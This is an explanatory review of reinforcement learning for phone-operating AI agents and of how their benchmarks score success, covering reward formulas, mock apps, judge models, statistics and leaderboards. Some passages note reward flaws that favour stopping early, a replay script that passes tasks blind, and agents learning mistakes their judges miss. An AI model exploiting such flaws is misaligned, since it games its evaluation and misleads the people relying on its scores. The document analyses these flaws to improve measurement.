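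*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) ÷ (standard deviation of *R*)

where *R* is the reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model can complete some of the time.

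#### What vivo rewards

vivo's reward gives credit for partial progress. Half of it measures how much of the task the agent completed, and the other half measures how economically it worked:

*R* = ½ × (sub-goals reached ÷ sub-goals needed) + ½ × (sub-goals needed ÷ steps taken)

For a task with four sub-goals, this produces some odd results.

| Attempt | Progress | Economy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
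| Four sub-goals in eight steps | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| Three sub-goals in eight steps | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| One sub-goal in four steps | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| Four sub-goals in sixteen steps | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

An agent that completes most of a task scores no higher than one that stops after a quarter of it. Even an agent that completes the whole task gets that same score if it takes 16 steps, which is within vivo's limit of 20. The economy term can also exceed 1. The report mentions no cap on this term, and without one, an agent that reaches one sub-goal and stops after two steps would score 1.125, more than the 1.0 for a perfect four-step run.

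The formula may be a simplified version of the one vivo used. According to the accompanying text, the second half measures how many of the steps were needed. If that half were the number of sub-goals the agent reached divided by the number of steps it took, the second and third attempts in the table would score 0.563 and 0.25, and stopping early would give no advantage.

vivo also has the judge rate each step as +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it took the task off course. The full advantage for step *t* of attempt *i* adds these ratings, *r*:

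*A*ᵢ,ₜ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) ÷ (standard deviation of *R*) + λ × (*r*ᵢ,ₜ − mean of *r*ᵢ) ÷ (standard deviation of *r*ᵢ)

The weight λ is 1 by default. Rewards are compared across the group, but ratings are compared only within the same attempt, and this difference determines whether the ratings can break the tie.

Suppose the attempt with three sub-goals has three steps rated +1, four rated 0 and one rated −1. The average rating is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so the step terms are +1.13, −0.38 and −1.89 respectively. Suppose the attempt with one sub-goal has one step rated +1 and three rated 0. The average is again 0.25, but the standard deviation is 0.43, so the step terms are +1.73 and −0.58. In both attempts, the terms for all the steps add up to zero.

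The ratings therefore can't rank one attempt above the other. They do help the model tell good steps from bad ones within each attempt, which is why vivo added them. But the single useful step in the worse attempt is reinforced more strongly than any of the three useful steps in the better one, because its attempt has fewer useful steps. If every step in an attempt is necessary, the ratings don't vary and provide no additional training signal.

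It is unclear how much harm this does in practice. Live RL clearly improved BlueLM-GUI. Because vivo selects tasks of medium difficulty, many groups should also contain complete successes that score well above the partial attempts. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else would avoid the problem, because every completed task would score above every incomplete one. But the model would then learn nothing from groups in which every attempt fails.

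The judge's reliability also matters. The first version of vivo's judge passed an attempt if it met any one of several conditions. The revised version requires every condition to hold, ties each to a particular screenshot, and judges the attempt five times. With the same reward formula, the change raised success on vivo's harder benchmark from 72.5% to 77.4%, or about seven more of its 150 tasks. vivo changed the rules and the number of judgements together, so the result doesn't show which helped more.

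### Real apps and mock apps

Attempts on real apps are slow, hard to reset and sometimes irreversible. For example, an agent practising on a food delivery app may place a real order. One alternative is to build mock apps that look and behave like the originals but hold invented data, so that software can reset them and check the result exactly.

In PhoneBuddy, Tang and colleagues compared the two approaches. They fine-tuned a 4B model on recordings from real and mock apps, then trained two copies of it with 50 rounds of RL each. One copy used only real apps. The other used real apps for half its attempts and mock apps for the rest. The mock apps came from PhoneWorld, a collection that Tencent rebuilt from recordings of real use. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. Human reviewers judged the fine-tuned model before RL and both trained copies on 150 tasks on real phones.

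| Test | Fine-tuned only (%) | RL on real apps (%) | RL on real and mock apps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-app tasks (50) | 34 | 54 | 62 |
| Cross-app tasks (50) | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| WeChat mini-app tasks (50) | 54 | 48 | 56 |
| All real-phone tasks (150) | 36.67 | 40.67 | 45.33 |
| AndroidWorld | 60.3 | 77.2 | 83.2 |

The overall figures rise steadily, and Tang and colleagues conclude that mock apps complement real ones. On real phones, though, the model completed 68 of 150 tasks after mixed training and 61 after training on real apps only, a difference that could easily be luck. The improvement on single-app tasks since fine-tuning, from 17 tasks to 31, is much more convincing, but cross-app tasks didn't improve.

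Tang and colleagues also write that training on mock apps alone isn't enough, but they didn't train a model only on mock apps, so their experiment can't show this. It also doesn't show why the mixture did better. Mock apps may offer more useful practice, or they may just give more accurate rewards. In PhoneWorld, fixed rules check the state of the app. On real apps, where the result may be stored on a company's server, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a list of criteria for each task and a Qwen model judged the screenshots against it. vivo gained almost five points just by improving its judge, so reward quality could account for much of the difference.

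Mock apps are useful only if they behave like the originals. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten apps from recordings using several methods, then checked 200 recorded workflows for matching screens, data and effects. Copies built in the style of Tencent's PhoneWorld fully reproduced 22.4% of the workflows, compared with 91.1% for their own method. PhoneWorld itself may be more faithful than this imitation. The imitation's errors were easy to miss. For example, tapping the control to disable quick payment in the delivery app Meituan opens a confirmation, but in the PhoneWorld-style copy the tap changed the setting immediately. A check of the final setting still passed.

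Errors in mock apps also affect the models trained on them. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of mock apps and tested it on 100 tasks, each in a mock app and on a real phone. One set had been checked against the original recordings, and the other only against the builder's own understanding of the app. Training on the first set raised the model's score by 16.7 points in the mock apps and 15.7 on real phones. Training on the second raised it by 17.7 points in the mock apps but only 9.7 on real phones, so the mock-app scores alone would have favored the worse set.

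Tang and colleagues suggest that PhoneBuddy struggles with cross-app tasks because PhoneWorld contains mostly single-app tasks. That may be only part of the explanation, because Wang and colleagues trained entirely on single-app tasks, and success on tasks that required going to a second app and back still rose from 26.0% to 50.7%. Their two-app tests ran in mock apps, however, so the results aren't directly comparable.

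### Training at scale

Alibaba uses both kinds of environment for Qwen-UI-Agent, on a much larger scale. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes up to 10,000 simulated environments running at once across phone, desktop, web and search tasks. To fit in more phones, the team runs Android in containers, which share the host computer's operating system and need fewer resources than full emulators. By comparison, *GSAR* (2026), which also trains phone agents with live RL, used 128 emulators on two machines.

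The physical setup has more than 100 phones with over 150 apps. Virtual screens let one phone run several apps at once, each controlled by a separate copy of the agent, which raised the number of attempts the phones could handle about twentyfold. A scheduler tracks which phones, accounts and connections are working and moves tasks away from those that aren't. A judge model separates the agent's failures from those of the environment, so that a dropped connection doesn't teach the agent to avoid a correct action.

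Before any live RL, the team fine-tunes separate models for different kinds of work, such as phone and desktop tasks, and merges them into one. The team then trains the merged model on individual actions that often go wrong, such as choosing between similar icons or stopping before the last step. This stage rewards the right type of action and accurate details, and penalizes repetition and mistakes with sensitive actions. It can't teach the model about delayed consequences, such as when an action looks right on the current screen but leads to a state from which the task can't be finished.

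The model has to attempt whole tasks, and each task needs a starting state and a reliable way to check the result. Coding agents create both. For example, they might fill a phone with a doctoral student's emails, files and calendar entries, all matching one another and related to a paper the student is preparing. Another model proposes tasks that fit this material, and the coding agents write programs to check the results. Several models then try each task to make sure the check works. About 10,000 tasks remained after this process.

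Each attempt earns 1 or 0 according to its final state. Some attempts run to more than 100 steps, though vivo stops them at 20 and Tang and colleagues at 30 during training. With only one reward for a long attempt, GRPO gives every action the same advantage, including bad actions in successful attempts and good actions in failed ones. These errors take many attempts to average out, which helps explain why Alibaba needs so many environments.

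The team also adjusts the mix of tasks as the model improves. Most attempts go to tasks that the model sometimes completes. Tasks it always fails or has mastered stay on a watch list with a few attempts each. The failed tasks get more attempts once the model begins to succeed, and the mastered ones are included in case it gets worse at them.

### Why the training data is often withheld

Cheng and colleagues point out that the makers of leading phone agents, including several with public weights, don't release their training recordings and disclose little about how they made them. For example, when the Chinese company Zhipu AI released its phone agent AutoGLM, TechNode's *Zhipu AI open sources AutoGLM, an AI agent model* (2025) listed models, software, demonstrations and documentation in the package, but no training recordings.

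Privacy is an obstacle to releasing recordings. A recording from a signed-in phone may show messages, addresses, orders and payment details, some of them belonging to other people. Wang and colleagues, who used recordings from consenting operators, describe how to release them responsibly. They check each recording for passwords, personal details, private messages and precise locations, and hide what they can or withhold the recording. They also consider the apps' terms of service and whether they have the right to redistribute what appears on the screen. This is manageable for the 1,570 recordings they used, but would be much harder for the several million samples in vivo's pre-training collection.

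Competition probably matters too. According to vivo's report, the best phone agents now stand out because of how quickly their developers can turn failures into better data, rather than because of the model's design. A company that believes this would lose less of its advantage by publishing a model than by publishing what it needs to train the next one. Recordings are also expensive to collect, particularly on physical phones.

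In the RL stage, much of what the model learns comes from working phones, accounts, apps and judges, which a developer can describe but can't simply upload as files. Mock apps are easier to share, which may be one of their main benefits for researchers outside the large companies.

### What public data has achieved

When developers withhold their training data, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a good score reflects general skill or training on tasks close to the test. In April 2026, Cheng and colleagues set out to provide an open alternative. Models trained on earlier public datasets had reached only about 30% on AndroidWorld.

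The method begins with a program that taps more or less at random through 20 Android apps. Software merges repeated screens into a map of each app, and Gemini 3.1 Pro describes each screen's functions. Gemini then combines functions from different parts of an app into tasks that a person might want done. The resulting dataset has about 2,800 tasks and 34,000 action steps, a small fraction of what Tencent used for PhoneBuddy.

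*OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the work with 11,600 recordings and more than 2,000 tasks for RL from over 110 apps, 35 of which imitate commercial apps. The table gives AndroidWorld results from both projects.

| Starting model | Public data | Before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OpenMobile | 25.5 | 51.7 | Not given |
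| Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenMobile | 47.6 | 64.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | OpenMobile-2 | 54.3 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | OpenMobile-2 | 67.1 | 80.8 | 79.9 |

Training on a few thousand public recordings doubled the score of the oldest model. Newer models score much higher before this training, so their final scores reflect progress by their makers as well as better public data. Both projects used a proprietary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the teacher. Anyone can use the recordings, but making more in the same way requires access to Google's service.

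Cheng and colleagues collected their data in AndroidWorld's own apps, so they may have trained on the test. They measured how similar their tasks were to the benchmark's and found that 3.5% scored above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Removing the most similar 10% of tasks barely lowered the model's score. Removing the most similar 40% lowered it clearly more than removing a random 40%. They attribute this to the loss of whole functions that the benchmark requires. These results are good evidence against copying, but the model was still trained in the apps it was tested on. On MobileWorld, which has longer tasks, the Qwen3-VL model improved from 9.4% to only 17.7%.

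Yan and colleagues tested whether training on a wider variety of apps helps. They kept the amount of data at 2,000 recordings and increased the number of apps from 15 to 53. Success in apps that the model hadn't seen rose from 60.7% to 67.5%, while success in the original 15 fell from 73.7% to 71.4%. A developer with a fixed budget therefore seems better off spreading recordings across many apps. On the hardest level of SPA-Bench, a test on physical phones, fine-tuning on their full dataset raised the 27B model's score from 31.9% to 57.4%.

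Open data can be used in ways its creators didn't plan for. *OSReward* (2026) used the first OpenMobile collection to train a model that judges whether an agent has completed its task. A good public judge model would help with the part of training where open projects have made the least progress.

In both projects, reinforcement learning (RL) added almost nothing on AndroidWorld, whereas PhoneBuddy gained 17 points there from RL on real apps alone. Cheng and colleagues had 244 suitable tasks and suspect that their environments were too limited and their training too unstable. Yan and colleagues used 512 tasks and found gains mainly where the test resembled the training. Their 27B model improved from 48.4% to 51.2% on MobileGym, which uses similar mock apps, and from 57.4% to 59.6% on SPA-Bench. PhoneBuddy also had more room to improve, since it scored 60.3% on AndroidWorld after fine-tuning,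 compared with 80.8% for the 27B model.

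## How is success on phone tasks measured?

A success rate depends on how the test decides that a task is done. On an emulator, software can check the phone's databases for the message that the agent should have sent. Commercial apps keep such records on their companies' servers, so on a real phone a model or a person usually has to judge from screenshots. Some older tests compare the agent's choices with a recording of a person doing the task, instead of running the agent on a phone.

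### Matching a recording one step at a time

AndroidControl is the main test that uses recordings. It contains about 15,000 demonstrations in 833 apps, according to *ScaleTrack* (2025). The model sees a recorded screenshot and predicts the next action, then sees the next recorded screenshot regardless of its answer. In the harder setting it gets only the overall goal, and in the easier one it also gets an instruction for each step. In the version *AppVLM* (2025) uses, a tap is correct if it falls within the element the person tapped in the recording.

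Scoring a model's actions against recorded answers is easy to run and repeat, but a screen often allows more than one sensible action. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025), which corrected the AndroidControl dataset, found this problem in 8.12% of the samples. In one, the task is to look for a venison goulash recipe, and the recorded answer is to type the words. A model that taps the search bar gets no credit, even though the tap has to come first. Other samples had vague instructions or reference answers that didn't fit the screen.

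*GUI-Libra* (2026) explains that matching a model's actions against a recording can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose two actions would work on a screen but the recording contains only one. Model A picks the recorded action 60% of the time and the other valid one 40%. Model B picks the recorded action 70% of the time and a useless one 30%. B scores higher, 70% to 60%, although A never makes a mistake.

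A recording doesn't show how the phone would respond to a different action. In a matching test, the next screenshot shows the right page even after a wrong tap, so a model can score well without learning to recover. *Android in the Wild* (2023), which introduced an early form of action matching, presented it as a less accurate method that needs fewer resources. Matching scores help check whether a model has learned the format and habits of phone use, but they are poor evidence that it can finish a task.

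### Checking the phone's internal state

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on an emulated phone with 116 tasks in 20 apps, and uses software to inspect the phone for the result. Each task is a template, such as sending a text message with a given wording to a given number, and a random seed fills in the details. Before each attempt, the software loads the starting data and sets the clock to the same minute on 15 October 2023. To check the text message, the software searches the messaging database for an entry with the right number and wording. For a drawing, it looks for the file. Where the internal state is hard to reach, as with a timer that the agent must set but not start, it reads the elements on the screen.

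The agent can take any route to the result but must reach it within a step limit, typically twice the number of steps that people needed. People completed 80.0% of the tasks. The apps are open-source or built into Android, and none needs a login. This keeps the test stable but leaves out shopping, food delivery and most other services that someone might want an agent for.

Kong and colleagues built MobileWorld to be harder while keeping this kind of check. It has 201 tasks in 20 apps, and 62.2% of them involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. The tasks also take about twice as many steps. To include workplace chat and social media, the team ran open-source substitutes on its own servers, such as Mattermost in place of Slack. MobileWorld uses four kinds of check:

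- For 95 tasks, software queries the database behind an app, for instance to find a reply that the agent should have posted on Mastodon.
- For 74 tasks, it reads files stored on the phone, such as the settings of an alarm.
- For 22 tasks, it compares the agent's written answer with the correct one.
- For 10 tasks, a modified app reports what the agent did, such as removing an item from a shopping cart.

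Of MobileWorld's 201 tasks, 45 require the agent to ask the user for something and 40 require outside tools. Kong and colleagues count 116 tasks that use only the screen, while the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* counts 117. Many published MobileWorld scores cover only these screen-only tasks, so they aren't comparable with overall scores.

These checks always give the same verdict on the same final state, but the verdict can be wrong. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reviewed attempts on OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark with similar scripts. The reviewers found no wrong passes, but one found 37 successes that the scripts had rejected and another found 35, with 34 in common. In one case, the agent saved a photo as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and two other names. Phone benchmarks can have the same fault. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical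 Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) found that eight MobileWorld shopping tasks failed in every run of every model because the app reported no data. Faults like these lower every agent's score and limit the highest score any agent can reach.

### Succeeding without looking at the screen

Another weakness of an emulator that always starts in the same state is that a script can complete tasks by repeating recorded taps, regardless of what is on the screen. D'Oro and colleagues at Meta wrote such a script, about one megabyte in size, from recordings of successful attempts by Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model. On 96 MobileWorld tasks, the script succeeded 41.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% for Gemini 3 Pro itself.

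The script did better because it kept one success from several tries. If a model completes a task with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that completes a task 30% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Researchers call this probability pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. After one success, a script that copies the successful attempt will complete the task on every later run if the emulator behaves identically each time. Pass@*k* suits programming, where someone can generate several programs and keep the one that works, but it is a poor measure for a phone agent, whose failed attempts may already have sent a message or placed an order.

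Like such a script, a model trained on successful attempts at the same tasks may rely partly on memorized sequences of actions, and its score wouldn't show this. To test a remedy, D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld, a benchmark of 15 imitation apps whose data, appearance and opening screen vary. A script copied from Claude Opus 4.6 completed 6.9% of the benchmark's tasks, while the model itself completed 45.7%.

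AndroidWorld has some protection against memorisation, because a script that types the message from an earlier run fails when the wording changes. But the wording changes only if the seed does, and Rawles and colleagues used a fixed seed for their main results. Testing on several seeds would make memorised action sequences less useful and also show how much the score varies.

### How a judge model reads an attempt

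Tests on real phones usually rely on judge models. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets 350 tasks in 94 widely used commercial apps. Many requests are open-ended, such as asking for a place to take the children at the weekend. Each task therefore comes with a written guideline that states what the agent must do, how good its answer or other output must be, and what it must not do. An agent fails if it pays for an order the user only asked to preview, regardless of how the final screen looks.

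The judge, called GRADE, works in two stages. In the evidence stage, it goes through the attempt step by step and records the relevant facts, such as which product the agent selected, what prices it compared and whether anything blocked it. It drops steps that add nothing. Recording facts step by step preserves details that appear only briefly, like a price on a screen that the agent left ten steps before the end. In the verdict stage, it compares the evidence with each part of the guideline and combines the results, using fixed rules to resolve conflicts. For example, an unresolved obstacle can make the attempt a failure even if the other requirements seem satisfied.

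Sui and colleagues compared GRADE with carefully reviewed human labels for 879 attempts. GRADE correctly passed 188 and correctly failed 580, an accuracy of 87.37%. It also passed 86 attempts that had failed and rejected 25 that had succeeded, so nearly a third of its 274 passes were wrong. Most of the wrong passes came from small visual details, such as the agent choosing the wrong item. Adding the verdict stage to the evidence stage helped somewhat, reducing wrong passes from 106 to 86. The choice of model inside the judge had a much larger effect, with wrong passes rising from 86 with Gemini 3 Pro to 279 with the older GPT-4o.

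Collecting evidence before judging generally seems worthwhile. In *EVIDENT* (2026), the same judge model agreed with people on 89% to 97% of attempts when given extracted evidence and on 58% to 72% when given the raw screenshots.

GRADE's errors don't affect all agents equally. It passed 88.3% of real successes and 12.9% of real failures. If those rates hold for every agent, one with a true success rate *s* should receive a score of about

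0.883*s* + 0.129(1 − *s*)

An agent that actually completes 10% of the tasks would score about 20%, one that completes 60% would score 58%, and one that completes 90% would score 81%. The judge's errors therefore raise the scores of weak agents and lower those of strong ones, shrinking a true gap of 50 points to about 38. Since most open-weight models are at the low end of this benchmark, their true success rates may be lower than the published ones.

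The rates may not hold for every agent, though. *MobileGym* (2026) audited a different judge on 118 real-phone attempts whose outcome wasn't obvious and found 10.2% of its verdicts wrong. The error rate was 8.5% before the agent was trained and 11.9% afterward, because the trained agent's attempts were more complex, but the difference was only two attempts. A second judge model made the same number of errors overall but a different number on each version of the agent.

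Human judgments aren't a perfect standard either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of phone attempts before they discussed their differences. Sui and colleagues also gave 100 visually ambiguous attempts to five non-experts. Even with the guideline, each matched the reviewed label on only 56% to 67% of attempts, while GRADE matched it on 73%. A judge model can be more consistent than a quick human check and still make too many errors to reliably rank agents with similar scores.

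### Majority votes and unanimous verdicts

Alibaba and vivo both use several judges per attempt but combine their verdicts differently. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes the method for MobileWorld-Real, a set of 409 tasks in 104 apps. Five judges each label the attempt a pass, a failure or an environment error, and the majority label becomes the verdict. This verdict matched human labels on 618 of 666 attempts, or 92.8%.

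This looks much better than GRADE's record, but the two samples contained very different shares of successful attempts.

| Measure | AndroidDaily judge (%) | MobileWorld-Real judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that people passed | 24.2 | 70.7 |
| Agreement with people | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Real successes that the judge passed | 88.3 | 96.6 |
| Other attempts that the judge passed | 12.9 | 9.2 |
| Judge's passes that were wrong | 31.4 | 3.8 |

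The last row of the table greatly exaggerates the advantage of MobileWorld-Real's judge, because its sample contained fewer failed attempts that it could wrongly pass. With the same error rates on a sample in which only 24.2% of attempts had succeeded, about 23% of the attempts it passed would have been failures. It still seems to be the better judge, mainly because it correctly passes more of the successful attempts.

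Voting removes random errors but does little about shared ones. If each of five judges independently passed 10% of failed attempts, a majority would pass less than 1% of them. The panel actually passed 17 of the 166 attempts that people attributed to a failure by the agent, about 10%. Either the individual judges pass far more than 10% of failed attempts, or they tend to miss the same details. The second seems more likely, because all five apply the same criteria to the same screenshots.

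vivo's MobileGUI-VBench has 150 queries in 40 apps. According to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, several judges with different sets of rules examine each attempt, and the attempt passes automatically only if they all agree. When they disagree, an expert decides, and vivo uses the decision to clarify the rules. This is a stricter procedure than a majority vote, and the different rules should make shared errors less common. It also takes more human work. The remaining risk is that every judge overlooks the same wrong date or address, in which case no person sees the attempt. vivo's description of the procedure gives no figure for how often unanimous verdicts are wrong.

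### Attempts that the environment spoils

On live phones, an attempt can fail because a login has expired or a company's server is down. MobileWorld-Real leaves such attempts out of the success rate. Suppose an agent completes 300 of the 409 tasks, fails 69 and meets an environment error in the other 40. Its success rate is 300 out of 369, or 81.3%, whereas it would be 73.3% if all 409 tasks counted.

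Excluding environment errors is reasonable if the aim is to measure the agent and not the network. But the phone's owner experiences those failures too, so the lower success rate, which counts them, better reflects what the owner sees. The higher rate also depends on sorting the failures correctly. In Alibaba's check of its judge, the panel labelled 25 attempts as environment errors. Human reviewers agreed on 19, attributed five to the agent and considered one a success. The panel also attributed nine environment errors to the agent. These mistakes almost cancelled out, giving a success rate of 73.8% by the panel's labels and 73.9% by the human ones, but they might not cancel out for each agent separately.

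Exclusion also means agents are scored on slightly different sets of tasks. If long tasks are more likely to run into a broken page, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set. vivo resets the phone and reruns the spoiled attempt, which keeps all 150 queries in the score. AndroidDaily has a person present to handle problems such as the screen switching off. It also ends each attempt after 60 steps or 40 minutes, so a slow model can fail by running out of time.

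### When the right answer is to ask or refuse

A test that rewards only completed tasks favours an agent that never hesitates. Each of MobileWorld's 45 interaction tasks leaves out a detail the agent needs, as in the earlier request to email Kevin, whose address isn't on the phone. If the agent asks, a language model playing the user supplies the detail, but it declines unrelated questions. Alongside the success rate, Kong and colleagues report a measure of how well the agent asks. A task completed after *c* questions earns 1/*c*, so a second question halves the credit. They divide the total by the number of interaction tasks plus the number of ordinary tasks in which the agent asked something needlessly, so needless questions lower the score.

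In MobileGUI-VBench, close to 40% of the queries require the agent to consult the user. An agent that makes a payment or a decision about private data without handing over control fails, even if it completes the task. Other queries ask for something impossible or unsafe, and the agent passes by refusing or asking for clarification. All of these results are combined into a single success rate, so a low score can mean either that the agent taps the wrong things or that it taps the right things without permission.

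The instructions given to each model also matter. An agent can hand over to the user only if its harness offers that action, and a model trained on the test maker's rules for using that action has an advantage. Kong and colleagues addressed the first problem by excluding interaction tasks for models that had no way to ask the user.

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends MobileWorld's emulator to cases in which the agent may have to do nothing. In 64 of the 192 tasks, the agent gets no instruction, only the time, the place, the state of the phone and a log of the user's past behaviour. When the user arrives at the office, for example, the agent might order the usual coffee, ask first or stay silent, depending on the user's habits. If the user says no, any further attempt to order counts against the agent. Fixed rules check whatever leaves a trace on the phone, and a judge model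 scores matters of preference. Such tests are closer to what people expect of an assistant, but they bring back the judge errors that emulator checks were meant to avoid.

### How much of a gap is chance?

Even a perfect judge can't remove the uncertainty of a small test. If *n* tasks are independent and an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the standard error of its success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an agent at 80% on AndroidWorld:

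√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 116) ≈ 0.037

The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, and the usual 95% range runs from about 73% to 87%.

| Test | Tasks | Value of one task (points) | Standard error at 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 0.86 | 3.7 |
| MobileWorld, screen only | 117 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| MobileGUI-VBench | 150 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| MobileWorld, all tasks | 201 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| AndroidDaily | 350 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
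| MobileWorld-Real | 409 | 0.24 | 2.0 |

BlueLM-GUI scored 84.9% on AndroidWorld, and Qwen3.8-Max scored 85.3%. These are the two scores behind vivo's claim to the best open-source result. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so the 0.4-point gap is less than half a task. A score of 84.9% equals 98.5 tasks, which a single run can't produce if every task is either passed or failed. The half could come from averaging several runs, or from a few combined tasks, such as turning on Wi-Fi and opening an app, where AndroidWorld gives half a mark for each part.

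Success rates vary between repeated runs by about as much as the formula suggests. Rawles and colleagues tested the same agent with three seeds and got 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. The lowest and highest results differ by eight tasks, which is larger than the improvement many papers report.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks gives a little more precision, because tasks that both complete or both fail don't indicate which agent is better. If the agents differ on 16 of the 116 tasks, with one completing ten of those and the other completing six, the leader is ahead by 3.4 points. Sixteen coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. Few reports publish the task-by-task results that this comparison requires.

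D'Oro and colleagues warn that the simple formula can also be too optimistic. Tasks in the same app share menus and conventions, so an agent that can't use the calendar may fail every calendar task. In their simulations, ranges that allowed only for variation between repeated attempts contained the true value 17% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The ranges reached 95% only when they also allowed for variation between tasks and between starting conditions.

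If an agent completes a task three times out of three, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if success were certain. For so few attempts, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which gives a range from 44% to 100% in this example. Even three attempts can take a long time on a real phone. Sui and colleagues ran each AndroidDaily task only once per model because a single attempt could take 40 minutes.

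### Who ran the test, and under what conditions?

Many comparison tables mix results from different teams. *SE-GA* (2026), for example, took the scores of several rival models from the UI-TARS paper and argued that using published values was fair. Copying scores saves a lot of work, and it is the only option for an unreleased model. But a copied score depends on the original team's harness, step limit and choice of tasks, which the new table may not mention.

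Those choices vary even between papers that use the same benchmark. *AppVLM* reports AndroidWorld results on 82 of the 116 tasks, because its agent couldn't answer questions. It also checks for success after every step, so its agent doesn't have to recognise that the task is finished. *AnchorGUI* (2026), by contrast, counts a run as a failure if the agent stops too early. Step limits also affect scores. Qwen-UI-Agent gained 3.4 points on MobileWorld, equivalent to four tasks, when its limit rose from 50 to 100 steps.

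Alibaba and vivo each lead on a real-phone benchmark of their own, and Alibaba researchers also built MobileWorld. The scores may still be accurate. Alibaba kept the MobileWorld-Real tasks and attempts out of its training data, and StepFun, which helped build AndroidDaily, reported that its own Step-GUI models completed under 30% of the tasks. But a developer's test tends to cover the apps and problems that the developer has been working on. vivo weighted MobileGUI-VBench towards situations that its earlier models had got wrong, and it also used the benchmark to compare versions of its training reward, so the test had already influenced the agent's development before the final score was measured. Alibaba and vivo also both train with judge models. If the training and test judges miss the same mistakes, the agent can learn to make those mistakes undetected.

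An agent can be trained in the same apps it is tested in, even if the test tasks are kept out of its training data. AndroidWorld's 20 apps are publicly available, so developers can collect as much practice data in them as they like, as the OpenMobile team did. A good score is then weaker evidence of how well the agent would do in apps it has never seen.

Commercial apps, by contrast, change between one test and the next. Sui and colleagues control the app versions and prepare the accounts, but they advise comparing only models tested in the same period, because companies still alter content and show different layouts to different users. In their May 2026 paper, the 32B "Think" version of GUI-Owl-1.5 completed 21.6% of AndroidDaily, while the Qwen-UI-Agent report, published about two months later, gives 60.9% for the "Instruct" version of the same size. The two versions differ, and the harness,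 the judge and the treatment of environment errors may differ too, so a model's score from one paper can't be ranked against another model's score from the other.

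## Which systems lead on AndroidWorld, the most used phone benchmark?

The best single models now complete about 85% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, and one of them, Holo4-27B, is free for anyone to download. When Rawles and colleagues introduced the benchmark in May 2024, their best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks and people completed 80.0%. Some systems that combine several models in an elaborate harness have reportedly completed more than 90%, but they should be ranked separately from single models.

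### From 30.6% to 85%

The 2024 agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which read each screen as text from the accessibility tree. Since then, developers have submitted their own results to a public leaderboard, without independent checks. The leaderboard separates models that choose actions with a fairly simple prompt ("single model" in the table) from agents that add planning, memory or more models ("larger harness"). The table also includes developers' own reports from 2026.

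| Date | System | Type | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Larger harness | 30.6 |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS, 72B | Single model | 46.6 |
| August 2025 | UI-Venus-Navi, 72B | Single model | 65.9 |
| September 2025 | AutoGLM-Mobile, 9B | Single model | 80.2 |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Single model | 69.7 |
| October 2025 | AskUI, with two Claude models | Larger harness | 94.8 |
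| October 2025 | AGI-0 | Larger harness | 97.4 |
| January 2026 | MAI-UI, 235B | Single model | 76.7 |
| June 2026 | PhoneBuddy, 4B | Single model | 83.2 |
| September 2026 | Holo4-27B | Single model | 85.1 |

AutoGLM-Mobile, from Zhipu AI, was the first single model in this history to pass the human score. A month earlier it had scored 75.8%. Zhipu then added pre-training data and trained the model on full-resolution screenshots, which let it complete about five more tasks.

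Agents can exceed the human score, particularly if they have practised in the benchmark's own apps. V-Droid trained on AndroidWorld's tasks as well as its apps, and reached 59.5% in March 2025.

A model's size no longer predicts its score well. Zhou and colleagues reported that MAI-UI scored 49.1% with 2B parameters, 70.7% with 8B, 73.3% with 32B and 76.7% with 235B. The largest version completed only seven more tasks than the 8B one. Six months later, PhoneBuddy scored higher than all four with 4B parameters, helped by a newer starting model and by practice in real and mock apps.

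### The current leaders

The next table gives the main single-model results. The Holo scores come from H Company's *Holo4* (2026) and its predecessor, *Holo3.1*. The rest come from the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, which compared 25 models in September 2026. Models marked "By September 2026" were in that comparison but may have come out earlier.

| Model | Date | Access | Size | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
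| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Service only | 2.4T-A95B | 85.3 |
| Holo4-27B | September 2026 | Open-weight | 27B | 85.1 |
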